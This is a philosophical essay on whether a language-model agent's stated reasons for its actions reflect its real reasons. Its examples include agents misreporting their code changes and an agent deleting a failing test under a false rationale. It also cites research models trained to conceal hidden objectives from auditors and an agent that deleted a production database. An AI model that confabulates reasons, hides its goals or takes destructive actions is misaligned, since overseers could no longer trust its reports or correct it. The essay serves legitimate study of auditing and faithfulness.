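# Whether a model's stated reasons for its actions can be checked against what it asserts

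## The question and the notions it needs

People now use language models as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A *stated reason* is the explanation a model gives for one of these steps, either when someone asks why it took the step or unasked, before taking it. Models also make claims about other things, such as which files they have read or what they can do. An observer can therefore ask whether a stated reason fits the model's other claims and actions, and whether a good fit would be any evidence that the reason is correct.

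Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a web application's tests, the short programs that check whether parts of the software work. The agent reads the files and reports that only the login test covers password expiry. Later in the session, it deletes that test. When the programmer asks why, the agent replies, "I removed the login test because it duplicated another one."

Something has gone wrong, though it isn't obvious what. The agent's report may be mistaken, its reply may be mistaken, or the reply may have little to do with why the agent removed the test.

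### What a stated reason can be compared with

The programmer can compare the reply with the model's other claims using only the transcript. If "duplicated" means that another test checks everything the login test checked, the reply and the earlier report cannot both be true of the same files. Both could be true if the agent wrote a second password-expiry test between the report and the reply, or if it used "duplicated" loosely for tests that mostly overlap. Even if the two sentences do conflict, the programmer still wouldn't know which to reject. The comparison also assumes that both sentences are assertions, meaning that a speaker presents them as true and is accountable for them. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output qualifies.

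The agent's account can also be compared with what it did. The log of changes shows whether it removed the login test, and whether it removed anything else without saying so. Such mismatches occur in working software projects. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a written description attached) from five coding agents. Their similarity score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as a poor match for the code. That figure is rough because the score uses crude signals, such as whether a long description goes with a large change. When checked against human labels on 600 pull requests, the score caught 55% of the bad descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not bad. Among 432 descriptions that annotators judged at least partly misaligned, the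 most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits. Reviewers rely on these descriptions, and they accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

A pull-request description mostly reports what changed, but a reason also helps a reader predict what the agent would do in other cases. If the agent deleted the login test because it was a duplicate, one would expect it to delete other duplicated tests too and to keep tests that duplicate nothing. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions its *simulatability*. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants had to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question. In a worked example from their instructions, a "robot" answers no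 to a first question and explains that Chinese is not commonly spoken in Brazil, so a reader may expect it to answer yes when the question is about Portuguese.

The process that produced the action is whatever happened inside the model before it issued the delete command. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects this process, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is accurate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' explanations of themselves are often very plausible but only questionably faithful.

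The term "the process" is less clear than it sounds. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits an agent's decision into a belief about the current state of its surroundings, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. The researchers tested a model moving through a grid world rendered in text, where they knew the best action in every state. Information relevant to the task could remain available inside the model even while it behaved badly. If coding agents resemble this model, one could still represent the login test as the only test that covers password expiry and delete it anyway. The fault would then lie in the preferences or the mechanism rather than the belief.

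To make this comparison, researchers need access to the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, and must choose when to read them. *Why2Speak* (2026) reads them before the model starts writing its reasoning and again after it has finished. If the early activations match the eventual explanation, the match must come from the model's internal state, because the explanation has not been written yet. Later activations may match only because they now carry the text the model has just written.

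### How a model comes to state a reason

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, the model takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next one,

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

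and a likely token joins the end of the text, which then goes back in as input. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous corpus. They then train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its responses, which is why it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

When the programmer asks about the login test, the model's context contains the original instruction, the report about password expiry, the delete command and the question. The model's reply is a continuation of that text. "Because it duplicated another one" is the sort of thing people write about deleted tests, so a model could presumably produce it whatever led to the deletion.

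*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent computes its answer to "why did you do X?" from a record of its actions, together with its goals, the conditions it relied on and its preferences among the options. If X is missing from the record, the agent answers "I didn't". A language model has no such record. Herrewijnen and colleagues take the strong view that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its decision, without information about how the decision came about, so genuine introspection is unlikely.

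That conclusion may be premature. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that models do nothing but predict tokens just because developers train them to do so. Information about the choice could also reach the explanation. As the model processes later tokens, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on the internal vectors it computed for earlier ones, including those in the delete command. Experiments are needed to determine whether this gives the explanation any useful information.

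A reason can also come before the action. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is text produced while working toward an answer or action. Millière and Buckner report that the most advanced models go through a training stage that teaches them to do this. In that version of the example, the agent writes "the login test duplicates another one, so I'll remove it" before issuing the command, so the reason is in its context when it acts. The reply to the programmer, by contrast, is an *after-the-fact explanation*, because the deletion is already in the context when the model writes it. Sometimes the requested format alone determines the order. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires an "answer" field followed by an "explanation" field, so the model writes the whole explanation after the answer.

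*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) contains a starker case. In its simulations the software sampled an agent's action separately from the answer the model had written, so the action sometimes contradicted the model's own rationale. Where other agents would have seen the mismatch, the software discarded the rationale and had the model write a new one to suit the action. The new rationale might be perfectly sensible. A random draw had nonetheless settled the action before the model wrote a word of it. (The design of the simulation produced these mismatches, so their frequency says nothing about how often models rationalise elsewhere.)

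People also look back at an event to ask why it occurred, and they deliberate by weighing the considerations for and against actions they have not yet performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* contrasts these two activities. With models, the order of the text is a poor guide to the order of the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's final answer could be decoded from its activations before the chain of thought had begun. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that prompting a model to explain itself may also change what it decides.

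### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, if a test duplicates another, that is a normative reason to delete it, because it takes time to run and checks nothing new. A normative reason to keep a test is that it is the only one covering password expiry. Normative reasons can conflict, and a stronger one may outweigh a weaker one.

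A *motivating reason*, or "real reason", is the consideration for which an agent acted and which the agent saw as favouring the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes this from a reason that supports the action, using the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government introduces it because several ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. Similarly, there might be an excellent case for deleting the login test, but the agent might have deleted it because the test kept failing and the next run would pass without it.

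*Explanatory reasons* include anything that explains why an action happened, even causes the agent never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity is his motivating reason, even though it never happened, because he sees it as favouring the killing. (Some philosophers would call it only an apparent reason, because they think reasons have to be facts.) Othello's jealousy and the fact that he believes she was unfaithful both help to explain the killing, but neither is a consideration in the light of which he acts. Some philosophers use the term more widely still, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention a sense that covers anything that features in any explanation.

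Explanatory reasons for what the coding agent did are easy to think of. Its training may have rewarded test runs without failures, or the word "tidy" in the instruction may have made it more likely to delete things. Its motivating reason is harder to find, and whether a language model has motivating reasons at all depends on what acting for a reason requires, which is disputed.

The distinction matters for a well-known finding about people. Psychologists asked participants to choose among items that were in fact identical. The participants tended to take the one on the right, and when asked why, they said it was better in some way. This is usually interpreted as *confabulation*, meaning that they gave, in good faith, a reason that played no part in the choice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, in which the item's position may have made it look better,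 and the person may have chosen it because it looked better. Position would then be an explanatory reason, and the stated reason would still be the motivating one. A model's defender could similarly argue that the word "tidy" made the login test look redundant, and that the agent deleted the test for that reason.

### Three senses of "correct"

Someone who asks whether the agent's reply was correct might be asking one of three questions. The first is whether the reply was *true*, meaning that another test really did check the same things. Reading the test files settles that. The second is whether duplication was a *good reason* to delete the test, which depends on the project. A bank that requires two independent tests for every login rule would not accept duplication as a reason. The third is whether duplication was the *real reason*, the one the agent acted on, and neither the test files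 nor the bank's policy can settle that.

The answers vary independently. Suppose another test did cover everything, password expiry included, and the agent deleted the login test only because it kept failing. The stated reason would be true and quite good, but it wouldn't be the real one. If instead the agent had misread the files and deleted the test because it thought it was a duplicate, when nothing else covered password expiry, the real reason would be the stated one, even though it was false. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a corresponding point about faithfulness, that a model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it got there.

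Experiments can also mix up these senses. *Why2Speak* measured how often a model's explanation matched a reference label for the type of intervention. Agreement was 37.8% for the base model, 42.5% after reinforcement learning (training by reward) for accuracy, and 47.4% after reinforcement learning for faithfulness. As the paper notes, agreement alone does not establish that the explanation reflects the computation behind the decision. The word "correct" is best kept for explanations that do reflect that computation, so a stated reason is correct when it names the motivating reason, while "true" and "good" keep their separate meanings.

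### Auditing by asking

Auditors, who examine models for unwanted behaviour or hidden goals, often begin by asking the model why it acted. The right next step depends on the real reason. If the agent removed the login test because it thought the login test was a duplicate, a better tool for comparing tests might prevent a repeat. If it removed the test because the test kept failing, that tool would not help, and the developer would have to look at how the agent was rewarded.

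Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent why. The headline quotes the agent's "confession", an after-the-fact explanation. In the quoted sentence, the agent concedes that there were strong normative reasons against the deletion but does not name the consideration for which it went ahead, which Crane would need to know to prevent another deletion.

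METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants independent investigators to look into incidents of this sort. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include how the agent's reasoning evolved during the incident and whether it took active steps to deceive people. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. This is a search for explanatory reasons, and it could succeed even if the agent's own account were worthless. Herrewijnen and colleagues say models' explanations can be useful for such audits, for debugging and for holding someone accountable, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

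Asking a model for its reasons sometimes works. Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training, so the researchers knew its objective in advance. By default the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score. The researchers then trained it never to admit the reasons for this behaviour, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, so auditors had to uncover the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, that the models do not confess to when asked. Researchers built all these models to conceal things, so they don't show how often ordinary models do so. They are useful because the researchers know the right answer and can check the model's account against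 it, which the programmer with the missing login test cannot do.

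## What makes a stated reason the real reason

The programmer who asked about the missing login test has only the agent's word that it deleted the test "because it duplicated another one". Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact would make that explanation correct. It might be a fact about what caused the deletion, about how the agent understood what it was doing, or only about which interpretation fits the agent best. Each view makes different evidence relevant to checking the explanation.

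### The reason that caused the action

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. Donald Davidson argued against this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that reasons make sense of actions, but held that they also cause them.

The argument uses the idea of a *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" toward a kind of action, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a whim, and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because they want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. For the coding agent, the pair would be something like a preference for removing duplicated tests and a belief that the login test is a duplicate.

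1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude and a belief of this sort.
2. A person can have such a pair, and perform the action it supports, without having acted because of it.
3. So "she did it because she had that reason" means more than "she had that reason and she did it".
4. Showing that the action was reasonable in the light of the pair does not supply the extra meaning, since the action was just as reasonable if something else moved her.
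5. Causation would supply it, and nobody has produced a satisfactory alternative.
6. So the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Step 2 is hard to deny. In one of Davidson's examples, a person poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. Both desires support the poisoning, but the poisoner may be wrong about which of them was the motive, so there must be a fact about which one it was. Step 5 is weaker because it is a challenge, not a proof. The philosopher A. I. Melden had tried to meet that challenge by appealing to context. In his example, a driver approaching a turn knows he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. Davidson replied that this context gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but doesn't show that he raised it for that reason.

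On this account, the agent's reply could be wrong because the agent never represented the login test as a duplicate, or because it had no preference for removing duplicates. Even if it had both the representation and the preference, the reply could still be wrong if the run of failures produced the delete command. A reader of the transcript could easily miss that last case.

(Davidson's primary reason is a pair of mental states, whereas the motivating reason is the consideration itself, in this case the duplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers long took motivating reasons to be mental states and that others have recently challenged this. For checking the reply it makes little difference, since a causal theorist can say that the agent acted on the consideration when the matching states caused the action.)

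A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch and, by the same action, alerts a prowler. Wanting light explains why the person flipped the switch, but not why they alerted the prowler. Similarly, "deleting the login test" and "removing the only check on password expiry" may describe the same deletion. The agent could have deleted the test because it thought the test was a duplicate, and had no reason for removing the only check on password expiry. If an auditor asks why it removed that check, the agent may invent a reason.

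Duplication could have caused this deletion even if the agent did not delete every duplicated test. On Davidson's account, people can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows, and whatever law covers the case may use physical terms and never mention rocks or windows. A reason is also usually one consideration among several, and a second duplicated test might have had something else in its favour. So one surviving duplicate does not refute the reply. More direct evidence would come from intervening on the agent's internal state and seeing whether it still issued the delete command.

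In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a simpler activity, the writing of rhyming couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The model therefore represented where the line was going, and this shaped the words leading there, which is much of what an intention does.

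A planned rhyme is less than a primary reason. It does not separate a belief from a preference, and the couplet experiment does not require the model to be able to report its plan. The grid-world experiments also suggest that a model can hold the relevant information and still act badly, so finding "duplicate" among the coding agent's activations would not be enough to show that the agent acted on that information.

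### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later concluded that causation was not enough either. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go for that reason, or intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

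In another case, from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must follow the route the killer had reasoned out, from trigger to bullet to wound. This condition excludes the stampede but doesn't help with the climber, because the problem there arises between his thought and the movement of his hand. Adding that the desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, since that want might also unnerve him. Davidson despaired of spelling out the missing condition and wrote only that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way".

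Something similar could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the programmer had told it never to delete a failing test. The agent judges that the login test is a duplicate and documents this in a long comparison, which pushes the programmer's instruction out of the context. Without that instruction, the agent deletes the login test because it keeps failing. If an experimenter reran the session and blocked the judgement about duplication, the test would survive. The judgement therefore caused the deletion, but the agent would still be wrong to give "because it was a duplicate" as its reason.

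An intervention can therefore show that a state affected the command without showing that it did so as a reason. To show that, researchers would have to trace how the state led to the command. This is rarely a problem with people, because everyone can recognise the climber's case as odd without defining oddness. But nobody has comparable experience of how a judgement normally leads to a command inside a language model.

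### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates that sense from two others. Someone who hears that the cafeteria is serving french fries and asks "Why?" may want evidence, such as a sign that said so. Someone who hears that the lights went out may want a cause, such as a blown fuse. In Anscombe's sense, the answer gives the person's reason for acting, such as "He needed more coffee" when a man suddenly leaves a lecture. An answer about something a person did can also give a cause rather than a reason, as in Anscombe's example of someone who knocks a cup off a table because they were startled.

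Anscombe defines the reason-giving sense of "Why?" partly by how a person can refuse the question. A person can refuse it by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or by pointing out that the movement was involuntary, but answering "For no particular reason" does not refuse it. If the coding agent says it deleted the login test for no particular reason, it accepts that the deletion was intentional. If it says it did not realise that its command would match that file, it denies that the deletion was intentional, and asking for its reason was a mistake.

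When the question "Why?" applies to an action, it can usually be asked again about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* retells Anscombe's best-known case, in which a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He works the pump to send water up to a house, and he sends the water to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same activity in a wider setting. The coding agent might similarly say that it is issuing a command to delete the login test, deleting the test to get rid of a duplicate, and getting rid of the duplicate to tidy the tests.

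Anscombe finds the same order in Aristotle's *practical syllogism*, a piece of reasoning that starts from something wanted and ends in action. The agent's syllogism would start from the premises that a set of tests without duplicates is easier to maintain and that the login test is a duplicate, and end in deleting that test. Such reasoning describes an order in the action itself, and Anscombe remarks that it would be absurd to set it out in full as an account of what went through someone's head. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* illustrates this with Vashti, who cracks an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. On Anscombe's view, cracking the egg and making the soufflé are steps in one action because of what Vashti understands herself to be doing throughout, and no earlier mental event has to have caused them.

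According to Anscombe, anyone who does one thing in order to achieve another must treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with the intention. Suppose the agent is about to delete the test, and the programmer points out that this will leave password expiry untested. If the agent means to remove a redundant test without losing coverage, it must stop or argue that the programmer is mistaken. If it agrees and deletes the test anyway, it was not acting with that intention. On Anscombe's account, "because it was a duplicate" is incorrect if duplication is not part of the agent's order of means and ends. The agent's response to objections is evidence about that order, and the programmer can collect it without access to the activations.

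Davidson's challenge arises again when two orders fit an action equally well. For example, deleting the login test was a step toward both a leaner set of tests and a run without failures. Anscombe discusses a man who knows that the water he is pumping is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She denies that he can settle what his intention is simply by telling himself what it is. Her account of what does settle it relies on a special kind of knowledge people have of their own actions.

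### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe argues that people usually know what they are doing *without observation*, in something like the way they know where their limbs are without relying on a tingle in the knee. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) gives the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board. She knows what she will write before she starts, so she cannot have learned it through feedback from her hand.

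Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge* and, following Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge, by contrast, derives from the things known. Newstead and Schwenkler both take "cause" to mean a formal cause, the thing that makes something the kind of thing it is. This is different from Davidson's meaning. On this view, the movements of Vashti's hand do not make an action without her understanding of what they are for, just as sounds alone do not make a meaningful sentence.

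Suppose a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. Both lists include "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective has recorded the wrong item and should correct his list. The shopper's mistake was in what he put in the basket, not in what he wrote, so he would not fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

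Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the list and the basket don't match, the detective changes the list, but the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs and reports are like the detective's list, and intentions and orders are like the shopper's. Frost (2012) considers direction of fit hopeless because it assumes a symmetry between theoretical and practical thinking that does not exist. That criticism does not affect the shopping story, which needs only the distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance, and Frost keeps that distinction.

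A coding agent's description of a finished pull request is like the detective's list, and a plan in its chain of thought is like the shopper's. An after-the-fact explanation is harder to classify, because it reports a past action and is also presented as expressing the intention behind it. Suppose the programmer shows the agent that the login test was not a duplicate. If the agent says it should not have deleted the test and restores it, it is treating the deletion as the mistake. If it says it really removed the test for being slow, it may be changing its stated reason to fit what it did, like a shopper who changes "butter" to "margarine" on the list because he bought margarine. The rewritten rationales in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* were changes of this kind.

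Restoring the test is still weak evidence that duplication was the agent's real reason for removing it, because an agent that has learned to agree with its users would apologise and restore the file whatever its reason had been. The programmer would learn more by also raising an objection unrelated to duplication and seeing whether the agent gives in just as readily.

It is doubtful that models have practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, which is knowledge of one's own actions that doesn't rest on observation. By the time the agent replies, the delete command is part of its context, and reading a record of one's own action looks like observation. The model can also draw on the internal vectors it computed while issuing the command, which is perhaps closer to remembering what one was doing. The line between practical knowledge and observation is not sharp for people either. The Stanford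 Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the body's sense of its own position surely informs people of their movements, and that it is unclear why this doesn't count as a kind of inner observation.

Some of Anscombe's defenders give up the requirement. Davidson described a man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once, with no idea whether it is working. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Schwenkler accepts that such cases occur and that knowledge of one's action may rest on perception. On his reading, the knowledge is practical because it guides the action and helps bring it about. Ozaltun argues against another way of weakening Anscombe's view, which would make practical knowledge independent of what actually happens. On Schwenkler's version, needing to read its own context does not prevent a model from having practical knowledge. The model would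 need a representation of its action that guides the action, and the planned rhyme is a small example.

Speaks raises a more damaging objection to Anscombe's definition and sees no way around it. People who deceive themselves can act intentionally and have false beliefs about why. Similarly, the agent could know that it was deleting the login test and still be wrong that duplication was the reason.

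### Moran on answering by considering the reasons

People look at the sky to answer whether it is going to rain, and they do the same when asked whether they *believe* it is going to rain. The American philosopher Richard Moran built an account of self-knowledge on this observation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Similarly, people normally answer "Why are you doing that?" by considering the reasons for doing it, without studying themselves. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts, on an analyst's evidence, that she resents her brother, although she can see nothing he has done to deserve it. She may be right, but she knows about her resentment only as she might know about somebody else's.

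A language model can follow the procedure. The coding agent can reread the two tests and say what favours deleting one of them. But this yields the real reason only if the agent's conclusions about what favours an action also control what it does. When a person is deciding whether to remove a test, concluding that it is redundant is normally part of the decision. If some other process produced the agent's delete command, rereading the tests would provide a normative reason and a convincing reply, but would not reveal the motive. The participants who chose among identical items may have done the same, looking at the item they chose and finding something good about it.

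So for Moran, the agent's reply has authority only where its actions match its verdicts. To test this, an experimenter could give the agent new evidence before it acts, such as a line in the login test that checks something no other test does. If the agent then concludes that the test is not redundant but deletes it anyway, its verdicts do not determine its actions.

Another difficulty is that Moran's account fits reasons given before or during an action much better than reasons given afterwards. Deliberation is about what to do, but the programmer asks after the deletion. A person who answers by considering the reasons afresh will give the wrong reason if their view of those reasons has changed since they acted. The wording of the programmer's question may be enough to change the agent's view.

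### McGeer on living up to the answer

The philosopher Victoria McGeer explains people's authority over their own minds by what they do after speaking. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that he is leaving early because he has to collect his son. His colleagues now expect things of him. If the son turns out to be at a friend's house, they expect him to stay, or at least to explain why he is leaving anyway. Because he knows this, he tends to act in a way that bears out what he said. His statement is partly an undertaking, and it is reliable partly because he makes it so. (The philosopher Robert Brandom bases a general account of assertion on commitments of this kind.)

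If the agent's reply is treated as an undertaking, it commits the agent to regarding duplication as what justified the deletion. The agent breaks that commitment if it later deletes a test that duplicates nothing and sees no need to explain the difference. The evidence lies in the agent's later conduct, which has to match its words, as a shopper's purchases have to match the shopping list.

McGeer's account assumes a speaker who persists long enough to do what it said it would. The coding agent roughly meets this condition within a session, because its reply stays in the context and can influence its later commands. A new session starts without the reply unless the software carries it over, and other copies of the same model never had it. Developers can also make a model's words and actions match by training either one.

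Committing to a reason also doesn't make it the reason for an earlier action. Suppose the agent deleted the login test because it kept failing, said that the test was a duplicate, and from then on deleted only duplicates. The programmer could use that explanation to predict what the agent would do next, but it would still be wrong about the first deletion. A person's stated reason usually explains the earlier action as well as guiding later ones, because someone who keeps to his stated reasons after speaking was already governing himself by reasons before he spoke. For a model, researchers would have to establish separately that the stated reason explains the earlier action.

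### The best overall reading

Davidson's later work, and that of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggests that there may be less to discover than all this implies. According to *interpretationism*, what someone believes, wants and intends is whatever the best overall interpretation of their words and behaviour assigns to them. Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing of a speaker's language or mind. To begin at all, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is largely rational and largely right about their surroundings. Dennett held that something has particular beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour, across many situations, by treating it as a rational agent that will do what those beliefs and desires make sensible. He called this taking the *intentional stance* toward it.

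The programmer would then check whether the whole session is better explained by the agent removing duplicated tests or removing failing ones. If it kept two duplicated tests that passed and deleted a failing test that duplicated nothing, the second explanation fits better and the agent's reply is probably incorrect, however sincere it sounds. The programmer can conclude this without finding a belief or a preference in the network.

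Interpretationism therefore requires less of a model than the causal view does, but it still requires a reasonably stable pattern of behaviour. Coding agents often show such a pattern within a session, where an observer can predict an agent's next step well by assuming that it is trying to finish its task. The pattern is less stable across sessions, because new instructions can give the same model a different role with different apparent aims. An interpreter may then understand the role well without understanding the model well.

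If the login test was the only test the agent deleted, and it was both duplicated and failing, the log may not show whether duplication or failure was the reason. The programmer can rerun the session once with the login test passing and once with its duplicate removed. If the agent deletes the login test in the first rerun and keeps it in the second, duplication looks like the better reading. For Dennett, if the two readings still fit equally well after every such variation, there would be no further fact to find. Davidson's 1963 argument requires a further fact about which of the two reasons caused the deletion. One can combine the views, as Davidson did, by letting interpretation settle which beliefs and desires an agent has and causation settle which of them it acted on.

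The American philosopher Ned Block objected to judging minds by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. An interpreter could make excellent sense of what the machine said, though no reasoning would lie behind it. Defenders of the behavioural approach answer that such a machine could never exist, because there are far too many possible conversations. A language model is not a lookup table, but much less reasoning may lie behind its good explanations than behind a person's.

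This makes it hard to know how much weight an interpreter should give the agent's own words. People's words get a lot of weight, and an interpreter who treated the agent's the same way would be inclined from the start to accept "because it was a duplicate". But ignoring them would discard the kind of evidence that most helps distinguish one human motive from another. How much weight they deserve depends partly on whether the agent was asserting anything when it produced that sentence.

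## Whether a model's statements are assertions

The programmer takes "only the login test covers password expiry" as an assertion by the agent and expects the agent to stand by it. But a speaker can utter a declarative sentence without asserting it, as when practising its pronunciation or testing a microphone. Even in ordinary talk, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. The German logician Gottlob Frege therefore distinguished the *content* of an utterance from its *force*, which makes it an assertion rather than a question or a supposition, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes several accounts of this force, which set different conditions for a model to count as asserting something.

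### Belief, knowledge and commitment

On one account, which goes back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Liars also make assertions, so a speaker doesn't need to have the belief. Davidson and Max Black suggested that speakers represent themselves as believing what they assert, whether or not they do. This is hard to make precise, because an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents himself, in some sense, as believing it, without asserting it. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish instead proposed that the speaker intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has the belief.

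To make assertions, a model would at least have to be capable of belief. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the activations of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. States like these function partly as beliefs do. On Bach and Harnish's account of assertion, a model would also need intentions about what its reader will think. Williams and Bayne considered models' reasoning about other minds brittle when they wrote, but they also doubt that adults form such elaborate intentions in most conversations.

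The British philosopher Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. An utterance is an assertion if the rule applies to it, even if the speaker breaks the rule. A model's false statements therefore don't show that it can't assert, any more than a person's lies do. The rule would explain why "How do you know that?" is a fair reply to most assertions, and why it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" merely because the lottery had a huge number of tickets.

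Critics think the knowledge rule is too strict. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 4:35 when it happens to be 4:35. They don't know the time, but they can properly tell a friend that it is 4:35. Jennifer Lackey's example is Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Stella doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but she seems right to say it. Lackey concludes that speakers need only good grounds. John Turri's early experiments on ordinary speakers favoured the knowledge rule, but more recent experiments favour a rule that requires justification. Turri had asked what a speaker "should" say, and participants apparently took this to mean what would serve the speaker's aims.

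A justification rule would be easier for a model to satisfy. If a model can have grounds for what it reports, it might be in Stella's position even without beliefs. But the rule has to apply to the model. Someone arranging ornaments that look like chess pieces can't make an illegal move, because they aren't playing chess. Much of the dispute about models is about what brings a speaker under the rule. Some philosophers think it is understanding the rule or intending to follow it, and others think people must be able to penalise the speaker for breaking it.

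Commitment accounts define assertion by the obligations it places on the speaker. C. S. Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, since the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim is false and there is no good excuse. For Brandom, an asserter takes on a duty to defend the claim and permits hearers to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that speakers can escape this duty only by withdrawing the assertion, and that they must withdraw it if it turns out to be untrue.

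In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili argues that philosophers have conflated two kinds of commitment. *Accountability* means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. *Discursive responsibility* means that the speaker has to answer legitimate challenges to its truth. Someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question "Is that true?" by saying that they don't know, but someone who says outright that Luca kissed Mara can't. For Marsili, assertion requires both kinds of commitment, and the speaker must also explicitly present the claim as true.

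Outwardly, the coding agent already does much of this. If the programmer asks "Is that true?", it can reread the test files and defend its report or withdraw it. But a commitment account requires that the agent *owe* the programmer a defence or a withdrawal. A vending machine that displays "Sorry" when it runs out of change doesn't owe anyone an apology. On this account, a model would have to be able to have obligations to count as an asserter.

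### Sanctions, responsibility and respect

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for asserting. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be likely, and a falsehood can be likely. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of being true, but they think that even such a model can't be sanctioned.

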